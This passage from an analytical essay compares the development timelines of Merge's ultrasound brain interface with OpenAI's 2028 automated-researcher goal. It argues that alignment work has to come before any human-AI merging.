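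If Bridge gets a useful signal through intact skulls, Merge could offer a wearable sooner than its founders suggest, but it would lose one of the things that set it apart. If Bridge doesn't, it becomes more likely that a good ultrasound interface needs a window in the skull. In either case, Bridge's device would still measure blood flow, with the same delay.

### Decades against March 2028

Merge plans in "decades rather than years". *Nature* expected its technology to take decades, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, and Avvenire put solid results more than ten years away. OpenAI, by contrast, aims to have an automated AI researcher, a system that can do AI research largely by itself, by March 2028, only 26 months after Merge's launch.

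Neuralink's history suggests that the longer estimates are reasonable. Musk founded the company in 2016, it first implanted a device in a person in January 2024, and it received permission for a pivotal trial in late 2026. On the same schedule, Merge would reach a pivotal trial around 2036. Merge can build on Forest's work on ultrasound, but it may need a new gene therapy, which Neuralink did not need.

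Neither date is firm. OpenAI could miss its target, and an automated researcher would not necessarily lead quickly to superintelligence. But the gap is so large that even a five-year delay in AI would leave Merge behind.

The gap most weakens the hope that merging would protect people from superintelligence. Musk wanted the interface to arrive before superintelligence, and Altman's 2017 argument also depends on people merging before a conflict breaks out. If AI research speeds up after 2028, Merge's device would still be in early trials or not yet in people. Neuralink is closer, but its participants control computers about as fast as they could with a mouse, which is too slow to keep pace with a superintelligence. Sutskever's version is less affected because it puts alignment before merging.

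The dates are a practical reason to agree with the critics who think alignment has to come first. Researchers will have to make the first very powerful AI systems safe without brain interfaces, though interfaces might still help with alignment later.

People who see the device as a better way to use AI can wait for it, but by the late 2030s AI may predict its users' wishes so well that a microphone is enough. The medical uses would lose less of their value, because a person who cannot speak or has a severe mental illness would still need the device.

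The delay also weakens the business case, because Neuralink may take the medical market first. Investors may still be willing to wait if they think AI will make the research much faster.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Merge will use AI models to speed up its research and plans an "AI operating system" to interpret brain activity. AI could suggest thousands of variants of a gas vesicle, predict which would respond best to calcium, and search for a virus shell that carries genes deeper into the brain. It could also find patterns in blood flow that the simple decoder in the monkey experiments missed.

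Trials in people are harder to speed up. Zhang lists the safety of long-term ultrasound exposure as an open question, and the only sure way to learn how five years of exposure affects the brain is to follow people for five years. Suppose Merge needs 20 years, 12 for design and laboratory work and 8 for trials. If AI makes the design and laboratory work ten times faster, it takes a little over a year, and the whole programme takes about nine. Even if that work took no time, the trials would last until 2034.

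Better predictions could also shorten the trials by ruling out designs that would fail, and regulators might accept less evidence for a device that patients badly need. But an AI that could cut decades of development to a few years would have to be far more capable than today's. People would then live with very powerful AI for years before the interface was ready.
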